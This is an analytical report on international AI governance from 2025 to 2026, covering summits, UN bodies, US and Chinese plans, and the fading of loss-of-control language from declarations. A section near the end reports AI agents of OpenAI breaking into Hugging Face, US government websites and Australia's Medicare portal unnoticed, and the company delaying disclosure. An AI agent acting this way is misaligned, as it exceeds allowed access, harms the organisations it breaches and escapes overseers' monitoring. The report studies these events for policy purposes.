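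The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. According to the Law Gazette, it and Britain refused "apparently for contrary reasons", and Ó hÉigeartaigh reports a widespread guess that the Americans disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion. Britain complained that the statement did too little about security, while the Trump administration seems to have thought that it tried to do too much about other subjects. The list of signatories alone would suggest that the two governments agreed with each other, and that China supported a safety process whose most specific agreements it had declined to join.

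### Vice President Vance's argument

JD Vance explained the new American policy in a speech on the second day. According to excerpts published by Reuters, he began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". According to the transcript in The Spectator, he added that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance argued that AI would transform medicine, work and national security, and that restricting it so early would stall the technology and protect the companies already in the lead. When a big company asks for safety rules, he suggested, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He objected to European laws that burden American firms, and the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes his warning that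 "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. The danger he dwelt on was political. In a passage quoted by DW, he said that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His case didn't depend on denying that AI could be dangerous. He conceded toward the end that some concerns about safety would remain, but thought that governments should concentrate on the opportunity.

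The point about large companies has some merit, but it does not address loss of control. If nobody can stop a system that acts against human intent, it hardly matters whether a large company or a start-up built it, or in which country.

Supporters of light regulation were delighted. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a "full-throated rejection" of European caution. Macron answered in his closing address, after Vance had left. He too wanted to cut red tape, but thought people would not trust AI without some regulation. His disagreement with Vance was therefore milder than the tone of Vance's speech suggested, and it hardly concerned catastrophic risk.

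Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that safety researchers, himself included, had been wrong to expect France to change the priorities but respect the process begun at Bletchley. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised his colleagues not to try to win back the next summit, in India, because a meeting that had to cover extreme risks, economic growth and social justice would do none of them well. He wanted separate talks about the most advanced models. He thought Washington might accept these more readily than a broad agenda, since they would not require the sweeping regulation that Vance opposed. Governments could start with a common enemy, such as criminals who use a powerful model to attack hospitals or power stations, and countries on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore, could mediate. He also thought a major AI security incident might change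 leaders' minds faster than any argument.

### An American plan and a Chinese one

In July 2025 the two leading AI powers published their AI policies three days apart. The White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on the 23rd, and China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on the 26th. The US plan is available in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), and China's plan is available from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

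| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Novel national security risks", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | "Unprecedented risks and challenges", with no example of a catastrophe |
| Control of AI | Research on how models work and on "AI control systems" | "Safety and controllability" as a principle, with risk tiers, testing and emergency response |
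| Rivalry | Stricter controls on chips; tests of Chinese models for censorship and hidden flaws | No rival named; a call to remove "technology barriers" |
| International bodies | Work with like-minded countries and counter Chinese influence | The UN as "main channel"; support for its new AI bodies |

The American plan is more specific about danger than Vance's speech would suggest. It warns that the most powerful systems might soon help people make weapons of mass destruction, and that adversaries will before long have models with the same risks as American ones. It directs the renamed American institute to test for these risks. It also calls for requiring every research institution with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary promises.

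These are dangers of misuse. Loss of control appears only indirectly, in a section that admits that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain a model's output. The drafters called for a research programme on the problem, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence. Even so, work on understanding and controlling models is much of what worried scientists had been asking governments to fund.

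Safety is the tenth of the Chinese plan's thirteen points, after energy, data and standards. Most of the plan concerns development, including power supplies, computing and help for poorer countries. Beijing's 2023 initiative called for lasting human control, but the 2025 plan uses the vaguer term "controllability". It proposes that countries share information about AI safety threats and develop ways to respond to emergencies. These measures could be useful if a system escaped, but the plan does not describe such an emergency.

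The two documents are hard to reconcile on rivalry. The Americans wanted allies to copy their export controls, and proposed tariffs and other penalties to make them comply. They complained that too many international bodies had promoted "burdensome regulations" or come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for surveillance. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The organization would give China a leading role, and might well appeal to developing countries that American policy treated mainly as customers.

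Both governments wanted better tests of AI systems and more research into how models reach their outputs, but neither offered to work with the other on this. The American plan also recommended that officials explore ways for advanced chips to report their location, to prevent smuggling to China. Similar technology might help inspectors verify a limit on AI training if the two countries ever agreed on one.

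### The price of consensus at the United Nations

On 26 August the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Chinese plan had urged this step, and Washington distrusted it. In September 2024 governments had decided to create both, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, but had not settled how they would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over those details, which took most of 2025.

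Successive drafts show what the negotiators gave up. In March they proposed a committee of 20 experts, appointed by the secretary-general, to oversee all the panel's work, and a separate advisory committee of 40, elected by the Assembly, according to the civil society group CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In May they switched to a single panel of 40, chosen by an independent appointment committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. By June they had dropped the appointment committee too. Under the final text, the secretary-general recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them, so member states make the final decision.

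The mandate itself is narrow. UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) contains these limits:

- The panel and the dialogue may deal only with non-military AI.
- The panel writes one summary report a year, with shorter briefs if it wishes, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
- The dialogue lasts at most two days a year and normally ends with a summary by its two chairs.
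- The UN Secretariat must support both from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations.
- The Assembly may decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

The panel's restriction to non-military AI matters most for existential risk. It comes from the Compact, and Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that the negotiators made it more explicit in their third revision. Armed forces may give AI systems access to weapons or secret networks, where a loss of control could do immense damage, and the panel is not allowed to examine that use. Many systems have both civilian and military uses. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, warned that such systems might escape scrutiny altogether.

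Some of the changes strengthened the panel. The June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the final resolution requires it. The negotiators also barred UN employees from the panel and allowed no more than two members from any one nationality or organisation, so the United States and China cannot fill it with their own experts.

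Developing countries also had to be won over. In June the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that negotiates alongside China, said it could not support the draft. It wanted more help for poorer countries and a stronger role for governments. The June draft listed one topic for the dialogue only as "capacity gaps". The final resolution expands this into a full paragraph on computing power, skills and access to AI, and adds open-source models as a topic. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

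The United States let the proposal for an advisory panel pass. It was willing to stand alone that morning, since it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it. It may have judged that a panel with no budget of its own was not worth opposing.

The resolution refers to AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and the dialogue's topics include safe systems and "robust human oversight". It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control, so its wording is weaker than Bletchley's. But it created a standing scientific body on which every UN member has a say, which the 28 governments at Bletchley had not done. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) calls the step "timely and substantive". The scientists' independence could make up for some of the vagueness, because nothing in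 the mandate prevents them from writing about loss of control in civilian systems, as they did in 2026.

### Red lines and "so-called existential risk"

On 22 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, a group of scientists, former heads of state and Nobel laureates urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) explains that the signatories wanted binding international rules. About 200 people signed at first, and the campaign later counted more than 300. Their list of dangers ranges from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. This breadth helped attract economists and human rights advocates, but it left governments to work out where the limits should be.

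The Security Council debated AI two days later. Bengio told the members that AI might one day operate irreversibly outside anyone's control and put all of humanity at risk. He said they should plan for this even if it was improbable, recommended the red lines, and called for research on verification. None of the five permanent members took up the red lines in their speeches, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting.

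Several governments nevertheless spoke more gravely than they had in the Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called AI both an existential threat and one of the greatest opportunities of her generation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, compared it to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said superintelligence was on the horizon. He talked about weapons, disinformation and miscalculation but did not mention loss of control. China's Ma Zhaoxu repeated that AI must remain under human control and criticized "high fences", a reference to American technology controls.

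Russia's change was the oddest. Its representative had played down the subject in 2023, but now its delegate warned that a race to outpace rivals with a poorly understood technology could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity. Russia lags far behind in AI and would gain if the leaders slowed down, so it had nothing to lose by giving the warning. The delegate still thought that the Security Council was the wrong place for the subject, and complained that the meetings at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had excluded most developing countries.

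Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, spoke for the United States. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he told the Council, and he also rejected global governance of AI. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he listed "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. He preferred cooperation between sovereign states and promised to export American AI to friends and partners.

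Kratsios went further than Vance had in Paris. Vance had declined to talk about safety, whereas Kratsios treated concern about existential risk as an obstacle. His position also differed sharply from the one Kamala Harris had taken in a speech in London less than two years earlier. But Kratsios's own office had helped write the July plan, which included research on controlling AI systems and tests for weapons risks. The administration was willing to work on parts of the problem as long as nobody called it existential or put an international body in charge.

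The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the next day. Delegates there discussed social, economic and scientific questions and left military AI aside, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with future AI disasters. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, later judged that many of the year's discussions about AI and international security had remained exploratory.

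In October the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published a more demanding appeal. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by CyberScoop. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered the appeal.

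The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement, but none of them was among the first signatories of the 2025 statement, which called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build. To agree to such a ban, the United States would have had to stop its leading companies from pursuing their main goal, three months after it published a plan called *Winning the Race*. China would have had to stop trying to catch up, and each country would have needed a way to check that the other had stopped.

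### Did the consensus collapse?

The American record makes it look as if agreement collapsed. Within nine months the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, revoked its main AI safety order, refused to sign the Paris statement, removed "safety" from its institute's name and mocked the idea of existential risk at the Security Council. If agreement between the leading powers is what matters, there was much less of it at the end of September than in January.

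The other explanation is that the Bletchley-era consensus had never bound anyone, so new leaders could change what they said. It is difficult to find a promise at Bletchley that the Trump administration broke, because the declaration committed its signatories to so little. The United States still sent a delegation to Paris, stayed in the network of institutes and continued to test models. It had no obligation to explain the change to its allies and gave no explanation, and they did not penalize it. The 58 countries that signed in Paris praised Bletchley in only one sentence.

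But governments with much the same leaders as in 2023 dropped the Bletchley Declaration's central warning as soon as the host stopped asking for it. Macron was president of France both when it endorsed the declaration and when his officials produced a text without the warning. Xi Jinping's government accepted both texts. India, Japan and Brazil signed in Paris too, and none of them is known to have insisted on keeping the passage about catastrophic harm. American pressure may explain part of this, if *The Times* was right about Washington's demands, though the French had changed the summit's name and purpose before Trump took office.

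The second explanation therefore fits the year better, with one correction. At Bletchley, a particular danger had gone on the agenda and rival governments had gained common words for it. That was a real achievement, although it obliged nobody to act, but it lasted only while the governments that organised the meetings wanted to discuss the danger. The institutions fared better because they had staff and work that did not depend on the next communiqué. The International AI Safety Report kept describing loss of control plainly after the summit's signatories had stopped mentioning it.

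## January to August 2026: New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai

A year after refusing to sign the Paris statement, the United States and Britain endorsed its successor, the New Delhi Declaration, along with China, Russia and the European Union. The declaration had more signatories than any earlier summit text, and it did not mention the risks of AI. Over the next five months, the G7 discussed which allies could use the most powerful American models, the UN held its first full dialogue on AI, and China founded its own AI organisation.

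### India's agenda

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and opened it to the public. About 300,000 people came, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), which called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Over 100 countries sent representatives.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the summit on 19 February with a speech urging governments to "democratise AI", above all for the Global South, according to a summary on his office's website (PMIndia, 2026). He contrasted India, which favours open code, with countries and companies that develop AI in secret. He also asked for labels to help people recognise AI-generated images and videos. He said that some people saw fear in AI and others, including India, saw fortune.

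Modi said that command over AI must remain in human hands. He compared AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the decision to the driver. The comparison holds only if people can always reject what an AI suggests, and the scientists who warn about loss of control doubt that they can.

The AI companies also promised less than before. At Seoul in 2024 they had agreed not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep within limits. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the new "frontier AI commitments" were about sharing data on how people use AI and improving models in neglected languages. The companies' leaders were still making alarming predictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a half-empty hall that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

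Severe risks came up mainly outside the negotiations. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG reports that Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, and that a researcher from the Chinese delegation took part in an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety (*I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events*, 2026).

### What the declaration says

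Most of the declaration is about spreading AI. The full text, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, including affordable access to computing, economic growth, skills and energy. Under another theme, "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments say a better understanding of "potential security aspects remains important", and recognise the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation".

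The declaration does not specify what AI needs to be secure against. The threat could be thieves who steal a model, terrorists who misuse one, or a model that deceives its operators. CEPA, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the text. An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026) described the declaration as cautious about safety risks, from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration names none of these dangers.

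| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Gravest danger named | Catastrophic harm, with "issues of control" | None |
| Source of the danger | Misuse and unintended behaviour of frontier models | Not stated |
| What governments promised | Joint research on frontier risks, national policies, another meeting | Continued cooperation on sharing AI's benefits |

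The New Delhi Declaration therefore falls below the lowest level on the scale for strength of wording, since even the Paris statement referred to risks. It also requires very little of governments. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and six times the governments "take note" of a charter, playbook or other project, which is diplomatic language for acknowledging that it exists. On the dangers of frontier AI, the declaration does not reach even the first level of the scale for obligation, which is naming a problem.

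India's government delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, AFP reported. It did not weaken the security passage to get them. The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to member states on 10 February, already contained the same wording. If anyone asked for a stronger warning, the request had failed before the ministers arrived.

### Why so many governments signed

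By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The total consists of 89 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. All 27 EU members signed, as did 26 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. The signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and twelve African countries, up from three African countries at Bletchley.

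The American signature was the most surprising. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated that Washington would "totally reject global governance of AI". He thought attention to "speculative risks" protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. But the declaration created no global governance and mentioned no speculative risks. Its signatories promised to respect national sovereignty, which suited his main message. He said "real AI sovereignty" meant owning the best available technology, and announced loans and volunteer engineers to help poorer countries buy it from American companies.

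Brookings inferred that the Trump administration might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told AFP that the American endorsement showed the agenda was "one that is AI-industry approved".

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, since the New Delhi text is no clearer about global governance and no more thorough on national security. The obvious difference was that the United States signed this time, though British ministers may also have wanted to please India.

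China kept a low profile because the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year and India is a strategic rival. Perrigo found China "all but absent", though it did send Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, who presented Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. According to Tsinghua University's institute, Chen acknowledged that AI brought risks that countries had to face together, but he emphasised help for developing countries. Beijing had no reason to refuse a text about access to AI.

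### The vote on the UN panel

The United States was much less accommodating at the UN. In August 2025 it had let the General Assembly create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote. When the Assembly met to appoint the panel's 40 members for a term beginning on 12 February 2026, the American delegate insisted on a recorded vote. She called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

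The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate said he supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to a state-owned bank. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

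The American objection overstated what the panel could do, since it can only summarise evidence and may not prescribe policy. Still, scientific assessments can help lead to rules, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, so a government that wanted no international rules on AI had some reason to resist early. Because the UN panel has no power to regulate, the administration's resistance also shows that it objected to more than binding law. Within about a week, it both opposed the panel and signed a declaration that 88 other countries eventually endorsed. The declaration did not mention catastrophic risks, but the panel could write about them even if Washington objected.

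The panel's supporters wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity building (helping countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries, and Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for their fair inclusion in AI governance. The EU stressed the panel's independence. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. Those procedures could matter a great deal for a subject like loss of control, on which experts disagree so widely that a rule requiring unanimity might leave little to publish.

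### The G7 at Evian

By June, many American allies feared being cut off from the best models. Perrigo had already found this fear among middle powers in New Delhi, after President Trump threatened to take Greenland by force. G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France on 15 June, three days after the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

There, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In a joint statement on 17 June, they also promised to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. They would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

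The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Trump and the other leaders for the talks on AI, the first time that AI company chiefs had attended a G7 working session, according to the G7 Research Group (2026). The group judged that the summit made fewer digital commitments than in earlier years, but that they had more substance. A request to named groups of officials is indeed easier to follow up than the promise at Bletchley to act "as appropriate". On the scale for obligation, the request counts as a promise of work on a problem. But the leaders chose economic subjects, and the strongest word reported from their statement is "risks".

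A trusted-partners scheme might limit misuse, but it does not reduce the risk of loss of control, and could increase it if more organisations run powerful models with weak safeguards.

The scheme offered nothing to China, which does not belong to the G7. In their economic talks, the leaders urged "countries with large and persistent external surpluses" to avoid distorting trade, a phrase that Euronews (2026) took to mean China. No developing country belongs to the group either, so governments in Africa and Latin America could influence a decision about access only as guests or customers.

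### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Developing countries had a much larger part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Most of these countries had not been invited to Bletchley. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers.

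The delegates had the scientific panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, less than five months after the panel was appointed. According to a United Nations summary, the panel warned that AI might do catastrophic harm "on its own" as well as in the hands of malicious users, and that it was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. The phrase "on its own" restored the distinction between misuse and unintended harm that governments had accepted at Bletchley and since dropped.

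Governments drew other conclusions from the report. Uruguay, again speaking for the developing countries, said in a statement published by the Group of 77 (2026) that the panel had confirmed what they had long argued, that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in a few places. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said the Dialogue's success would depend on whether more countries gained access to knowledge, money and technology. The statement endorses human oversight in a list of principles but does not mention catastrophic harm.

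This reading of the panel's report was selective but not dishonest, since the panel did find that AI capabilities were concentrated. A country with hardly any computing power cannot slow frontier development, and it has urgent uses for AI in schools and hospitals. Its diplomats will naturally spend their few minutes on something they might get.

The European Union had less excuse for leaving out the risk of AI escaping human control, since its own code of practice for AI developers covers it. In the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technological advances at any cost. It added that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of sharing information in time and preparing across borders. But the "considerable societal risks" it described were harm to children, attacks on power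 grids, energy use, financial instability and the loss of income for artists and journalists.

China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke in a session on the divide between rich and poor countries. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), he defended the UN as the "main channel" for AI governance and every country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He did not mention loss of control, but that proves little given the session's topic. The United States had already criticized the Global Dialogue in February, when Kratsios complained that it kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". The EU and Group of 77 statements hardly fit that description, since much of each is about what AI could do for economic growth.

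Delegates also spent nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Panellists in that discussion thought that existing safeguards lacked evidence and human oversight, according to a summary by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. Whatever delegates said there about losing control of AI, it did not become one of the meeting's main conclusions. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

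- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh opportunities against risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Large gaps in computing, data and skills persist, and closing them needs investment and cooperation.
- Human rights matter at every stage of AI development, especially the protection of children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These points commit nobody, because the Dialogue was not meant to produce a negotiated text. They belong at the bottom of the wording scale, with "risks". Only the panel's scientists had stated the graver danger, and they would do so again in more detail in September.

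### China's new organisation

Ten days later, China formed its own coalition. On 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more countries joined soon after, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

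Unlike the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the new organisation is based on a treaty and has a permanent seat in Shanghai. Its leadership and internal rules were still unsettled in August. China had described its purpose in terms of development, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) said it would help countries "fully unleash the unlimited potential of AI" and narrow the gap between rich and poor. This was very different from 2023, when China's ambassador compared AI to a "wild horse" and wanted to restrain it.

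The organisation is also in some tension with China's support for the UN. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, describes it as an independent body outside the UN system, although China's ambassador had called the UN the main channel ten days before the signing. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, which may have reassured governments that it and the UN would not compete. But Beijing has far more influence over an organisation based in Shanghai than it has in the General Assembly.

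The conference ran from 17 to 20 July and drew official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). President Xi gave the main speech and presented the organisation as part of a fairer system of global AI governance.

### Was the divide widening?

Institutional developments support the conclusion of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing written for a dialogue on 23 July. In June the United States discussed trusted access with its closest allies, and in July China signed a treaty with countries that are mostly outside that group. The United States had already voted against the UN panel, which China voted for. No G7 country is among the founders named in the reports on China's organisation.

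What the two governments said to other countries was more alike:

| Subject | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Countries need "strategic autonomy", with the help of American technology | Countries have a right to choose their AI products freely |
| Developing countries | Loans, technical volunteers and exports | Capacity building and a new organisation |
| Dangers | "Speculative risks" distract from opportunities | AI brings risks that countries must face together |
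| Who should govern AI | National governments | National governments, with the UN as "main channel" |

Each promised poorer countries independence and hoped they would achieve it with its own technology. The similarity therefore reflects competition as much as agreement, since the two were seeking the same customers. They still disagreed strongly about who should govern AI.

The other countries did not divide neatly into two camps, however. Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Serbia helped found China's organisation a few months after endorsing the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States. They had little to gain from choosing between China and the United States while both were offering help.

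The summer's meetings also provide little evidence of whether the United States and China could agree on loss of control, because neither raised it prominently there. China had once spoken of pausing AI at critical moments, and the Trump administration's plan had called for research on controlling AI systems, but at these meetings both mostly talked about access. Their leaders would discuss AI with each other later in the year.

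### What wider participation gained and cost

The number of countries endorsing a summit declaration more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Governments that had complained about exclusive forums could now sign the same texts as the great powers, help appoint the scientists and question them in Geneva. Wider participation also shifted the discussion toward the unequal distribution of AI, with good reason, since a meeting of 163 delegations that ignored the issue would not have represented them. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

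Governments gave up the warning about risk to reach this agreement. CEPA argued that the New Delhi Declaration was broad "by design", because playbooks and guiding principles create no firm expectations about testing or liability. In Geneva, the Group of 77 was willing to call for safe AI and human oversight, so governments did not have to drop the word "risk" to include poorer countries. The United States opposed risk language most strongly, and it is at least plausible that the drafters in New Delhi left it out to secure American support.

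Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubted that wide agreement would have achieved much. He told Perrigo that almost all frontier development happens in the United States, with a little in China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with anyone else. If he is right, an agreement between the two would do more to prevent a loss of control than a declaration with 89 signatures. But both will be more likely to keep such an agreement if other governments understand the danger well enough to notice violations.

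A weak text can lead to a stronger one. The parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits on CFCs through regular scientific reviews. The UN now has a panel of scientists that must report on AI every year and a meeting at which governments discuss the findings. But it has no limits on AI to tighten, and nothing obliges governments to respond when the scientists tell them AI could cause a catastrophe on its own.

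## September to December 2026: AI incidents, the leaders' call and a divided UN

After Seoul, no summit declaration warned that people might lose control of AI. But in September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries called for tighter control of frontier models, and in November six governments signed a text that explicitly mentioned loss of control. In the meantime, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, including some government computers.

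### The summer's break-ins

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by July, and in September the public learned of other targets. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a commentary sharply critical of the AI companies, compiles the cases from press reports. In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents had also broken into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American capital markets. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found these intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. In June another of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. OpenAI admitted a further intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards.

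The company learned of the Australian intrusion in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, it published a protocol for reporting incidents and a list of its own incidents, which omitted the Australian case. Görgen also relays a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI employees had warned managers about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

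Someone who shares Yann LeCun's view of the Hugging Face case could blame the incidents on a careless company. Better monitoring would probably have caught some of the intrusions, but a developer cannot stop an intrusion it has not noticed. The incidents are therefore evidence about how well developers oversee their agents. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody is known to have died and people could still switch the agents off.

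The incidents mattered to governments because they had already happened. At Bletchley, ministers had only forecasts from scientists, some of whom disagreed. By the autumn of 2026, Australia's prime minister could cite an incident involving his own country's health portal.

### Warnings from the companies

In the weeks before the UN General Assembly, the heads of the largest American AI companies also warned about where their own firms were heading, according to the Finnish presidency's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

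Dario Amodei of Anthropic was among the most active. Görgen reports that Amodei dined alone with President Trump on 27 September and the next day gave Senate majority leader John Thune suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion. About 80 of the 261 pages of its prospectus covered risk factors, including possible catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

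A prospectus is ambiguous evidence of what a company believes. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk because investors can sue over one that the company concealed. But the warning was not advertising, and few firms tell prospective shareholders that their industry might end humanity.

The companies also had an interest in who would write the rules. Since July, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for the industry, including how companies should report incidents. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the laboratories would have to create it without the government. JD Vance had suggested in Paris that large companies might ask for safety rules that served themselves, and a standards body run by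 three market leaders is the kind of arrangement he meant. The companies' warning could still be sincere even if they stood to profit from the remedy, so governments could not settle the matter by judging the companies' motives.

### A week at the United Nations

World leaders arrived in New York on Monday, 21 September. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the UN's scientific panel warned that day that current safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned a year earlier for a ban on developing superintelligence.

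On Tuesday António Guterres used his farewell address as secretary-general to ask for the "responsible pacing" of AI. According to the Finnish presidency, he also listed uncontrolled AI as one of three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate crisis and inequality. In 2023 he had told the Security Council that AI's creators were warning of such risks, but this time he made the claim himself. His list used "existential" more loosely than the scientists do, as Kamala Harris had in London.

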